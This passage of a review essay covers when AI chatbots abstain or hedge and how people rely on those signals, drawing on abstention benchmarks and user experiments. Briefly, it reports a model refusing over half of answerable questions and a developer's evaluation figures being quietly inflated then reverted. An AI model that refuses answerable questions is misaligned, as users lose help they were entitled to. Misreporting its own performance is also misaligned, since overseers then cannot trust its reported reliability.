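This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the best strategy is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. With a threshold of 75%, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points, although the paper prints 2. The table shows the average score for answering, compared with zero for "I don't know".

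| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties for wrong answers for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because reasonable people will disagree about how serious an error is. A model could then adapt to whatever threshold the test sets, instead of guessing how cautious to be under a hidden penalty.

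The argument depends on developers trying to score well on public tests, because the scoring on those tests is separate from the reward used in training. But experiments do show that training rewards affect whether models abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports training models with a reward for saying "I don't know". Changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and false answers, and a moderate reward cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

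Developers probably face pressure from users as well as from tests. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that people were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, so a company that trains its model to please users could also end up making it abstain less.

Changing the scoring also can't make up for a chatbot's poor ability to tell its mistakes from its correct answers. A heavy penalty would make chatbot A abstain on everything, since it is never more than 82% confident, and a light one would make it answer everything.

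### Too few admissions and too many

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of abstention that year, found that models often guessed instead of abstaining. It gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. In one, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Other questions had false premises, were about events after the model's training, or depended on personal opinion.

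Models were good at abstaining on questions to which nobody knows the answer but poor at it on most other kinds of unanswerable question. They abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset of known unknowns and almost none in a medical dataset. Size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally well. Models were usually right when they did abstain, so an "I don't know" was good evidence that a question had no definite answer. A confident reply was poor evidence that a definite answer existed, because models often answered unanswerable questions too.

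Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Some reasoning models expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite final answer. Longer reasoning generally made the models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the model Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' account.

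AbstentionBench is a limited guide to when a model deserves trust. A model that can detect when a question lacks a crucial detail may still be unable to identify which of its ordinary factual answers are wrong. AbstentionBench also counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions. A smaller language model graded the responses, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time in a check.

Models can also abstain too much. On one factual task in HalluLens, another benchmark from 2025, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest rate of false statements among the answers it attempted. But Nahar and colleagues note that it also refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. A developer who advertised only the low rate of false statements would make the model look far more useful than it was.

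### Abstention and errors in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of hard factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes partial answers and abstentions. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. A model that gets 96 of 100 questions right and the other four wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, although it is wrong on only 4% of the questions.

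Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the benchmark's launch that even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives hallucination rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Several newer models hallucinate much less. The leading results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* include hallucination rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This version, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results are not exactly comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's 88%. But removing easy questions seems unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

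The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the same results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. The remaining 10% were abstentions or partial answers.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the two known figures are a net score of 54 and the hallucination rate of 11%. If r is the share of right answers, then:

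r − 0.11 × (1 − r) = 0.54

This gives r = 0.65 / 1.11, or about 59%. The last column below is selective accuracy, with partial answers counted as withheld.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Right among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 gives more right answers, but nearly a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Carbon. Which is better depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer who can test each suggestion in seconds may prefer Fable 5.1, while a patient about to take a tablet may be better off with Carbon. Error rates in ordinary use are likely to differ from these, because both companies have since released newer models and everyday questions are easier.

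Argon's 4% also has a drawback. Its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly, and it must have withheld or only partly answered about half.

OpenAI's models have improved too, though the size of the improvement is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. Abstaining more often at random would have lowered accuracy, because some of the withheld answers would have been right.

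OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these figures were briefly changed to 2% and 9.4% in the launch announcement, then changed back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's technical report on the model gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. The 4.2% and the 51% could both be correct if the two tests used different questions or divided by different totals, but outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributes to the gap.

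According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Scoring has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. AA-Omniscience's net score is equivalent to their scheme with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, so guessing raises the expected score only when a model is more than 50% confident. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a low hallucination rate also counts for 5% of the overall ranking of models. Accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%, so a developer still gains more from right answers than from avoiding wrong guesses.

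### How much trust these abstentions earn

Under the selective-accuracy formula, abstentions justify a rise in trust of ((1 − c) / c) × (a − w), where c is coverage, a is the model's accuracy if it answered every question, and w is the accuracy it would have had on the questions it withheld. For Gemini 4 Carbon, c is about 63%. The benchmark does not measure w, because nobody made the model answer the withheld questions. It does not measure a either, because its "accuracy" score counts every abstention as a failure. Carbon's a is 59% plus whatever part of the withheld 37% it would have got right.

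The calculation therefore needs an assumption about w.

| Would-be accuracy on withheld questions | Rise earned by Gemini 4 Carbon | Rise earned by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 16 points | 3 points |
| Same as on answered questions | none | none |

In the middle row, for example, Carbon would have been right on about 77% of all the questions, 16 points below its selective accuracy of 93%.

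Comparing the two Mythos models suggests which row is realistic. If they have about the same knowledge, the extra questions Mythos 5.1 answered are ones Mythos 5 would have withheld. Since the net score fell slightly, a little under half of those extra answers were probably right. Those questions were probably also the easiest of the ones withheld, so accuracy on the rest should be even lower. If Carbon's abstentions work in a similar way, they justify a rise of more than 16 points for its other answers.

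Fable 5.1 abstains too rarely to make the answers it does give much more accurate. Even if every answer it withheld would have been wrong, abstaining could raise accuracy by at most about 8 points. On questions this hard, almost one in four of the answers it gives are wrong, so a user who took its occasional "I don't know" as a sign that the others were safe would be misled.

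## How a hedge changes reliance on the answer that carries it

A chatbot with low confidence in an answer can still give it with a hedge and let the user decide whether to rely on it. Ideally, people would then reject more of the wrong answers and keep following the right ones. In experiments, hedges have sometimes had this effect and sometimes made people doubt right and wrong answers alike. Much of the difference depends on which answers the researchers chose to hedge.

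### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an experiment that later studies have built on. They gave 404 crowd workers in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three also saw replies from a fictional search engine. The researchers adapted these replies from ones Microsoft's Copilot had given. Four of the eight replies were wrong.

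One of those three groups saw only plain replies, beginning with "Yes" or "No". In the other two, half the replies began instead with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Kim and colleagues chose the hedged replies at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right.

People gave the same answer as the AI on 80.9% of questions when all its replies were plain, and on 74.8% when half of them had first-person hedges. The first-person hedges also raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, a statistically significant gain, although Poelitz and colleagues later described the experiment as showing no gain in accuracy. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy 67.9%, and neither figure differed significantly from the plain group's. People with no AI were the most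 accurate, at 74.2%, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separated the right answers from the wrong ones. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

| | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (matched without seeing it) | 78% | 35% |
| Plain replies only | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, unhedged replies | 92% | 56% |
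| First-person group, hedged replies | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged replies | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, hedged replies | 83% | 52% |

Within the first-person group, a hedge reduced agreement with the answer containing it by 8 points when the answer was wrong and by 3 when it was right. An impersonal hedge reduced agreement more, and by nearly the same amount whether the answer was wrong (15 points) or right (12 points).

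First-person wording still worked better overall because of its effect on unhedged replies. People in the first-person group followed unhedged wrong answers less often than people who saw only plain replies (56% against 67%), while the impersonal group followed them as often as the plain-reply group did. People who saw "I'm not sure" seem to have become more careful with all the system's answers, and those who saw "It's not clear" mainly with the hedged ones. Each group had only about 90 people answering eight questions each, so differences of a few points may be noise.

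Participants' explanations fit this reading. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed its own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. Gaertig and Simmons found a similar pattern with human advisers. People rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for describing an event as uncertain. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for plain replies), while impersonal hedges did not. A company that wants people to keep using its system therefore has a reason to prefer impersonal hedges, even though they did less for accuracy.

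### Hedges as a prompt to check

People couldn't use randomly placed hedges to tell which answers were wrong, so the gain in accuracy most likely came from checking. People in the first-person group said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. They said they had used the AI's answer for 57% of the hedged answers and 73% of the unhedged ones. Impersonal hedges also made people take about 23 seconds longer per question. Searching the web worked better than trusting this AI, so anything that sent people to the web was likely to help.

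With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could do harm. Let r be the share of hedged answers that are right. If people reacted to impersonal hedges as they did in this experiment, the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, would be:

15.2 × (1 − r) − 11.7 × r

Hedging at random helps users on balance only when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, which gained users 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lost them 3.0 when it was right, the same calculation gives a limit of about 74%. The estimates behind these limits are imprecise, and people might react less to hedges from an AI they had found to be good. Still, random hedging by a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would probably make its users' answers worse.

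The gain also depends on people being able and willing to check the answer. Kim and colleagues put links in every reply, and their participants knew they were in a study and had nothing else to do. Someone reading a hedged answer about ibuprofen on their phone while queuing at a chemist may follow or ignore it without checking.

### Plain, doubtful and emphatic answers

When an AI hedges a right answer, people may keep the same opinion but hold it less firmly, which counts of agreement can miss. To measure such shifts, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 participants use a slider to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI's reply. The reply was hedged, plain or emphatic. A hedged reply might name the host of the 2016 Olympics with the words "I believe it might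 be Rio de Janeiro", a plain one had no words of doubt or emphasis, and an emphatic one used words like "undoubtedly".

Across both tasks, people moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged reply, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. They were also more likely to change sides after a plain reply than after a hedged one. Emphatic replies were not significantly more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, perhaps because the insistence put some people off.

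The AI was always right about the factual claims, although participants didn't know that, so any loss of influence on those claims was underreliance. People moved away from the AI's position after 22.7% of hedged replies and 17.6% of plain ones. Some of them had misread which side the AI was on, but this happened about as often with plain replies as with hedged ones. A reader who sees "it might be Rio" may take the doubt as a reason to think it was somewhere else.

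Tone made the most difference to people who started with weak beliefs. These people have the most to gain from good advice, so they are likely to lose the most when an adviser needlessly hedges a right answer.

Wu and colleagues link their result to an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with an AI's help. Medium uncertainty in the AI's wording led to more trust, more satisfaction and better play than either high or low uncertainty. But the "medium confidence" replies in Wu and colleagues' study contained no hedge, so their result favours plain answers over moderate hedges, at least when the AI is right. The higher average scores in Codenames also don't show whether players rejected more bad suggestions or accepted more good ones.

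Tone can also affect how closely people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers one picture of a social situation with an AI's moral verdict and its reasoning. Some explanations were sound. Others left out a step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. They changed only a few words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). The workers were asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

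In Park and colleagues' study, 50.4% of readers reported an error when an explanation's tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Confident wording therefore seems to have reduced scrutiny more than hedging increased it. These figures appear to include sound explanations, because they are much closer to the average for all explanations (about 48%) than to the average for flawed ones (about 58%). Since 15.5% of readers reported an error in the sound explanations, some of the extra errors reported in hedged explanations may have been false alarms. However, the effect of tone was clearest for missing steps, the hardest flaw to notice.

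Readers who reported an error in a flawed explanation trusted the AI much less than those who didn't (1.99 against 3.12 on a seven-point scale). Removing "definitely" and "without doubt" may help some readers notice a mistake, but in this experiment tone had no significant effect on average trust or on agreement with the verdict.

### Bars, labels and shaded words

Developers can also show doubt outside the text of the answer. In principle this is more precise than a verbal hedge, because a reply about a drug may contain a well-known fact, a shaky inference and an invented dose, and a single "I'm not sure" at the start doesn't show which parts are doubtful.

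Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They asked 192 people medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, again with four right and four wrong replies. A quarter saw no marks of uncertainty. The rest saw a bar with one number for the whole reply, a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the less certain words.

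The shaded words increased reliance, raising agreement with the replies from 67% without marks to 73%. Agreement rose about as much for right answers (83% to 89%) as for wrong ones (52% to 57%). The bar may have made reliance less appropriate, since agreement fell from 83% to 77% on right answers and rose from 52% to 55% on wrong ones, but this pattern was not statistically significant. The diagram hardly changed agreement with either. None of the formats significantly changed people's accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

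With the diagram, people searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% when the reply had no marks, and they were less likely to open the links in the reply. They were also less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram gave people a way to judge the reply without leaving the page. If so, it replaced checking other sources, which is probably what made first-person hedges useful, with figures from the same model that had produced the errors.

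The formats differed in how they measured confidence as well as in their level of detail. The bar and the diagram showed the confidence the model stated when asked, while the shading was based on token probabilities, so a false sentence in predictable words would have very little red. That might explain why shading made wrong answers more convincing, and a better measure of doubt could give a different result.

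Simple labels have had small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chat about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence. The sign was a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about sources, such as a warning that few sources gave the same instructions.

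On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated answers marked as low confidence 3.62 on average and those marked as high confidence 3.77, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Marking an answer as low confidence lowered belief in it about equally whether it was right or wrong. Even the answers marked as low confidence were rated above the midpoint of the scale on average.

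As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the marks were unrelated to correctness. But here participants only rated a screenshot, so they had little chance to find out more when they saw a mark of doubt. The study also measured opinions rather than reliance.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about confidence figures and found that they interpreted the figures very differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One person assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Even a perfectly calibrated figure of 85% could mislead someone who interprets it that way.

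In a separate survey of 1,000 people, 79% said it would be important to know when an AI was not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information online or read the AI's sources. They may want a warning mainly so they know when to look elsewhere, and a percentage alone doesn't direct them to another source.

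### Matching the words to the model's confidence

When hedges are random, people can learn from them at most to be careful in general. A better test is whether people can use hedges that are more common on wrong answers.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers, calculated from its token probabilities, with readers' confidence in those answers. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

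In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style and tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. In the second, another 179 people read explanations that began with words of low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. Longer explanations also made them more confident, even when the extra length made the answers no more accurate.

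Steyvers and colleagues then tested wording that matched the models' internal confidence, with doubtful words for low confidence and firm words for high confidence. People estimated the models' accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement matters more here, because a general increase in doubt could have produced the first.

Two features of the design probably made the matched wording look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. First, the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, so confidence was very low on an unusually large share of them. Right answers are easier to tell from wrong ones when confidence varies that much. Second, the participants estimated probabilities for answers they mostly couldn't judge themselves, and they didn't have to act on those estimates. Even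 so, these results show that people can take useful information from words of doubt when the wording matches the models' confidence.

### Hedges on wrong answers only

The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much difference well-placed hedges could make. In it, 210 adults in the United Kingdom watched recordings of the game from the point of view of the person telling the AI which piece to place. After each move, they read the AI's message and chose whether to carry on, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The AI had placed the right piece in only 36% of these moves.

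Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the original messages, which often just repeated the person's own vague description. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third and fourth added hedges to that description. In the third, an oracle (a procedure with access to the right answers) hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth, the AI's own stated uncertainty determined which moves were hedged. The fifth kept the original messages but let participants see the board.

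| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79% | 78% |
| Precise descriptions | 79% | 57% |
| Descriptions, oracle's hedges | 74% | 36% |
| Descriptions, AI's own hedges | 60% | 50% |
| Original messages and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Precise descriptions expressed no doubt, but they reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without reducing acceptance of right ones. People could compare a description such as "the pink piece with the clockwise spiral" with what they had asked for and see the mistake. The oracle's hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, and participants then told right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board.

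Out of 100 such moves, of which 36 are right, the oracle's hedges would stop people from accepting about 13 wrong moves and about 2 right ones. The AI's own hedges would stop them from accepting about 4 wrong moves and about 7 right ones.

The next table shows where those changes came from. Each cell compares acceptance with descriptions alone to acceptance in the version with hedges.

| Type of move | Oracle's hedges | AI's own hedges |
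|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right, hedged | no such moves | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, unhedged | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, unhedged | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The oracle's hedges significantly reduced acceptance of the wrong moves they were attached to. Acceptance of hedged right moves also fell slightly, but that drop was not statistically significant. The AI's own hedges reduced acceptance of right moves by 38 points and of wrong moves by 16, though the 16-point drop was not significant. People reacted to the words of doubt in both versions, but when the hedges were the AI's own, they had no way of knowing that many of the hedged moves were right.

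Hedging some moves might make people more likely to accept wrong moves that have no hedge, because they could take its absence as a sign that the move was right. Acceptance of these unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62% with the AI's own hedges, but fell from 51% to 37% with the oracle's. Seeing the oracle's hedges on moves that really didn't fit the instructions may have encouraged people to read the other descriptions more carefully. But each version had only about 42 participants, and differences of this size on a subset of moves could easily be chance.

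Poelitz and colleagues go a little further than their results when they conclude that a hedge based on the AI's own uncertainty "can do more harm than good". Compared with descriptions alone, those hedges had no statistically significant effect on how well people separated right moves from wrong ones, though they did significantly worse than the oracle's hedges.

The AI's hedges were also unusually bad. Across all the recorded games, its stated beliefs separated right moves from wrong ones somewhat better than chance, but on the moves in this experiment they did no better than chance. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves. The result is therefore more like another test of random hedging than a test of what a good model could do.

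The oracle is unrealistic in the other direction, since a system that could identify its wrong answers could correct them. Participants were also judging someone else's game, and their choices had no effect on it. The comparison still shows that the same words can help people sort good answers from bad or make them reject good ones, depending on where the words appear.

### What an imperfect hedge is worth

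Most chatbots' confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUROC of models' confidence, a measure of this separation on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, at about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Suppose a health chatbot with an AUROC of 0.8 answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If its confidence scores follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, then hedging 12 of its 20 wrong answers (60%) means also hedging about 14 of its 80 right ones (17%).

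| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 14 | 12 | 54% |
| Unhedged answers | 66 | 8 | 89% |

These hedges are informative, because a hedged answer is much more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. But someone who rejected all 26 hedged answers would avoid 12 errors and lose 14 correct answers. Rejecting them might be sensible for questions about drug doses but not for questions about houseplants. If the chatbot hedged 26 answers at random, rejecting them would avoid about 5 errors and lose about 21 correct answers.

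The best response to a hedge like this is usually to check. If the man with high blood pressure asked a pharmacist about only the 26 hedged answers, rather than all 100, he could catch the 12 errors and keep the 14 good answers. The wording and format of a hedge affect whether he checks. In the medical experiment, "I'm not sure" led people to go to the web more often, but it may also have made them warier of the whole system. Similar wariness could make the man doubt the 66 right answers he doesn't need to check. If a diagram keeps him on the page and he doesn't check elsewhere, he could be left with all 12 errors, even if the chatbot placed its hedges well.

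## What people decide when the AI gives no answer

When an AI abstains, the user has to decide alone. Developers of abstaining systems usually assume that people then decide as they would have without an AI.

Researchers build this assumption into their tests. They collect the AI's answers and people's unaided answers to the same questions, then calculate how often the pair would be right if the AI answered some questions and people answered the rest. Let c be coverage, s selective accuracy, and h people's accuracy on the questions the AI withholds. Then:

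team accuracy = c × s + (1 − c) × h

The figure for h comes from people who had no AI. If being told that the AI has no answer changes how people decide, h is wrong, and so is the estimate of how well the system will work.

### Withheld predictions in hospital cases

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 American clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty in breathing. Its three common causes are pneumonia, normally treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three or none of them, so each case requires three separate decisions.

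Each clinician worked through nine written cases based on real patients. The first three came without AI. In the other six, an AI scored each possible cause from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The researchers, who knew the correct diagnoses, had picked out 28 of the AI's 135 predictions. Only about one in ten of those 28 was right. Three of each clinician's six AI cases contained at least one of the 28. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see these predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, next to the AI's remaining predictions for the same patient.

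The table covers only decisions about the conditions on which the AI's predictions were bad.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Bad predictions made clinicians significantly less accurate. Withholding those predictions brought needless treatments back to the level seen without AI, but did not reduce missed treatments. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more when the AI's prediction was withheld than when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment for patients with this condition.

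A simulation would have assumed 62% accuracy on the withheld predictions instead of the actual 55%. That would overstate accuracy across all predictions by only about 1.5 points, because the AI withheld about a fifth of them. The seven-point gap was also not statistically significant. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily conclude that the assumption was sound and overlook the statistically significant rise in missed treatments.

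The clinicians also estimated how likely each diagnosis was, and the researchers had chosen diagnostic accuracy in advance as their main outcome. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% when the AI showed its bad predictions and 62% when it withheld them, so withholding them prevented almost all of the loss. But missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% when the bad predictions were withheld, while false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. Neither change was significant, but withholding predictions may have made clinicians more willing to rule a condition out.

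The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any difference between those cases and the later ones. A group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have shown how large this effect was.

### Silence read as "no"

Clinicians may have taken the AI's silence to mean that the patient did not have the condition, though the researchers had tried to prevent this. Clinicians in the silent group could not see any AI output until they had picked the correct meaning of a deferral from three options. The correct option was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. But someone can pass such a check and still treat a blank as a low score several patients later.

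Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge things as likelier when they come to mind easily. If the AI gives heart failure a high score and gives no answer on pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. Heart failure also seems to explain why the patient can't breathe, so the clinician may be less inclined to look for a second cause.

Clinicians also found the cases slightly harder when the AI gave no answer. On a four-point scale, they rated the difficulty at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with the bad predictions and 1.27 when the AI gave no answer. If they held back from treating cases they found difficult, that would also produce more missed treatments.

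Experience with decision support tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI gave no answer. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its starting level of 61%. Perhaps these clinicians had learned what it means when a tool gives no answer.

That comparison is exploratory, and the researchers did not test it for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Profession alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points). A "clinical decision support tool" need not involve AI, so it is unclear whether the experienced clinicians had used AI tools before.

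### When silence makes people more careful

In another experiment, telling people that an AI had abstained made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind can set off the camera. In their system, an AI sorts most of the photographs and passes the hardest 1% to people. They estimated that this would cut the time people spend checking photographs from about 302 hours a month to 3.

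In one study, 198 people judged whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The AI had declined to classify these photographs, and its predictions were right for half of them. Each person saw some photographs with a note that the AI had deferred, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither. The figures marked "about" come from combining the averages in the paper.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
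|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Told that the AI had deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it would have said. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note led people to expect a hard picture and concentrate more, though they did not record how long people looked. That would fit Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which adding "I'm not sure" to randomly chosen answers led people to check more.

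The benefit might not last in real use. In the experiment, pictures with the note were mixed with pictures without it, so people could use the note to decide where to make an extra effort. In the planned system, people would see only pictures the AI had deferred on. If every picture carried the note, it would soon stop drawing attention to any of them. Bondi and colleagues warn that their results probably won't hold for every dataset, use or level of expertise.

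### Complete and partial silence

People answered only one question about each photograph, so when the AI abstained and its prediction was hidden, they had no AI output to go on. The clinicians had three related questions about each patient and often saw the AI's answers to some of them, which could influence how they interpreted a missing answer.

Suppose the man with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether his dizziness comes from his tablets, dehydration or an ear infection. If it says it can't tell, he still has three possibilities to consider. If it says the tablets are a likely cause and dehydration an unlikely one, but that it can't judge how likely an ear infection is, he already has an explanation and may forget about the infection.

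This explanation for the different results is plausible but not established. The experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of working without AI. An experiment that kept the cases the same and varied only how many predictions the AI withheld would test it better.

People's decisions may also depend on when they learn that the AI has no answer. In the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants chose an answer first and then saw either advice or the message "No advice available". One group received no advice on two of the four decisions, and its accuracy across all four rose from 73% before the AI's message to 83% after it. In the group that always received advice, accuracy rose from 72% to 91%. The first group's smaller gain is about what one would expect if people kept their first answer when they received no advice and otherwise benefited from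 advice as much as the other group.

Silence therefore seems to have been neutral in that experiment, though people missed advice that would have been good. The clinicians, by contrast, saw the AI's silence before they recorded any decision. Asking them to commit to a view first might stop them from treating the silence as a hint, but it would take time on every case, including those where the AI gives useful advice.

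People differ in how they experience an AI's silence, even when it doesn't change their decision. In the finance experiment, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI than with the one that always advised (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Other participants reported the same effort with both (2.81). Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that when the AI abstains, confident people don't have to reconcile its advice with their own opinion, while less confident people lose help they were counting on.

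### When withholding beats answering

An AI that abstains can be worth having even if people are less accurate with it than they would be alone. It may only need to leave them more accurate than an AI that shows its doubtful answers would. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) compared these two options by asking 108 people to decide whether phrases written by shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear, and the software always labelled them correctly. Ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". For those, one group saw correct suggestions, one saw none and one saw wrong ones.

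People labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. The 7-point gain from correct suggestions was not statistically significant, but the 27-point loss from wrong ones was. If the AI's suggestions would be right a share r of the time, showing them gives an accuracy of:

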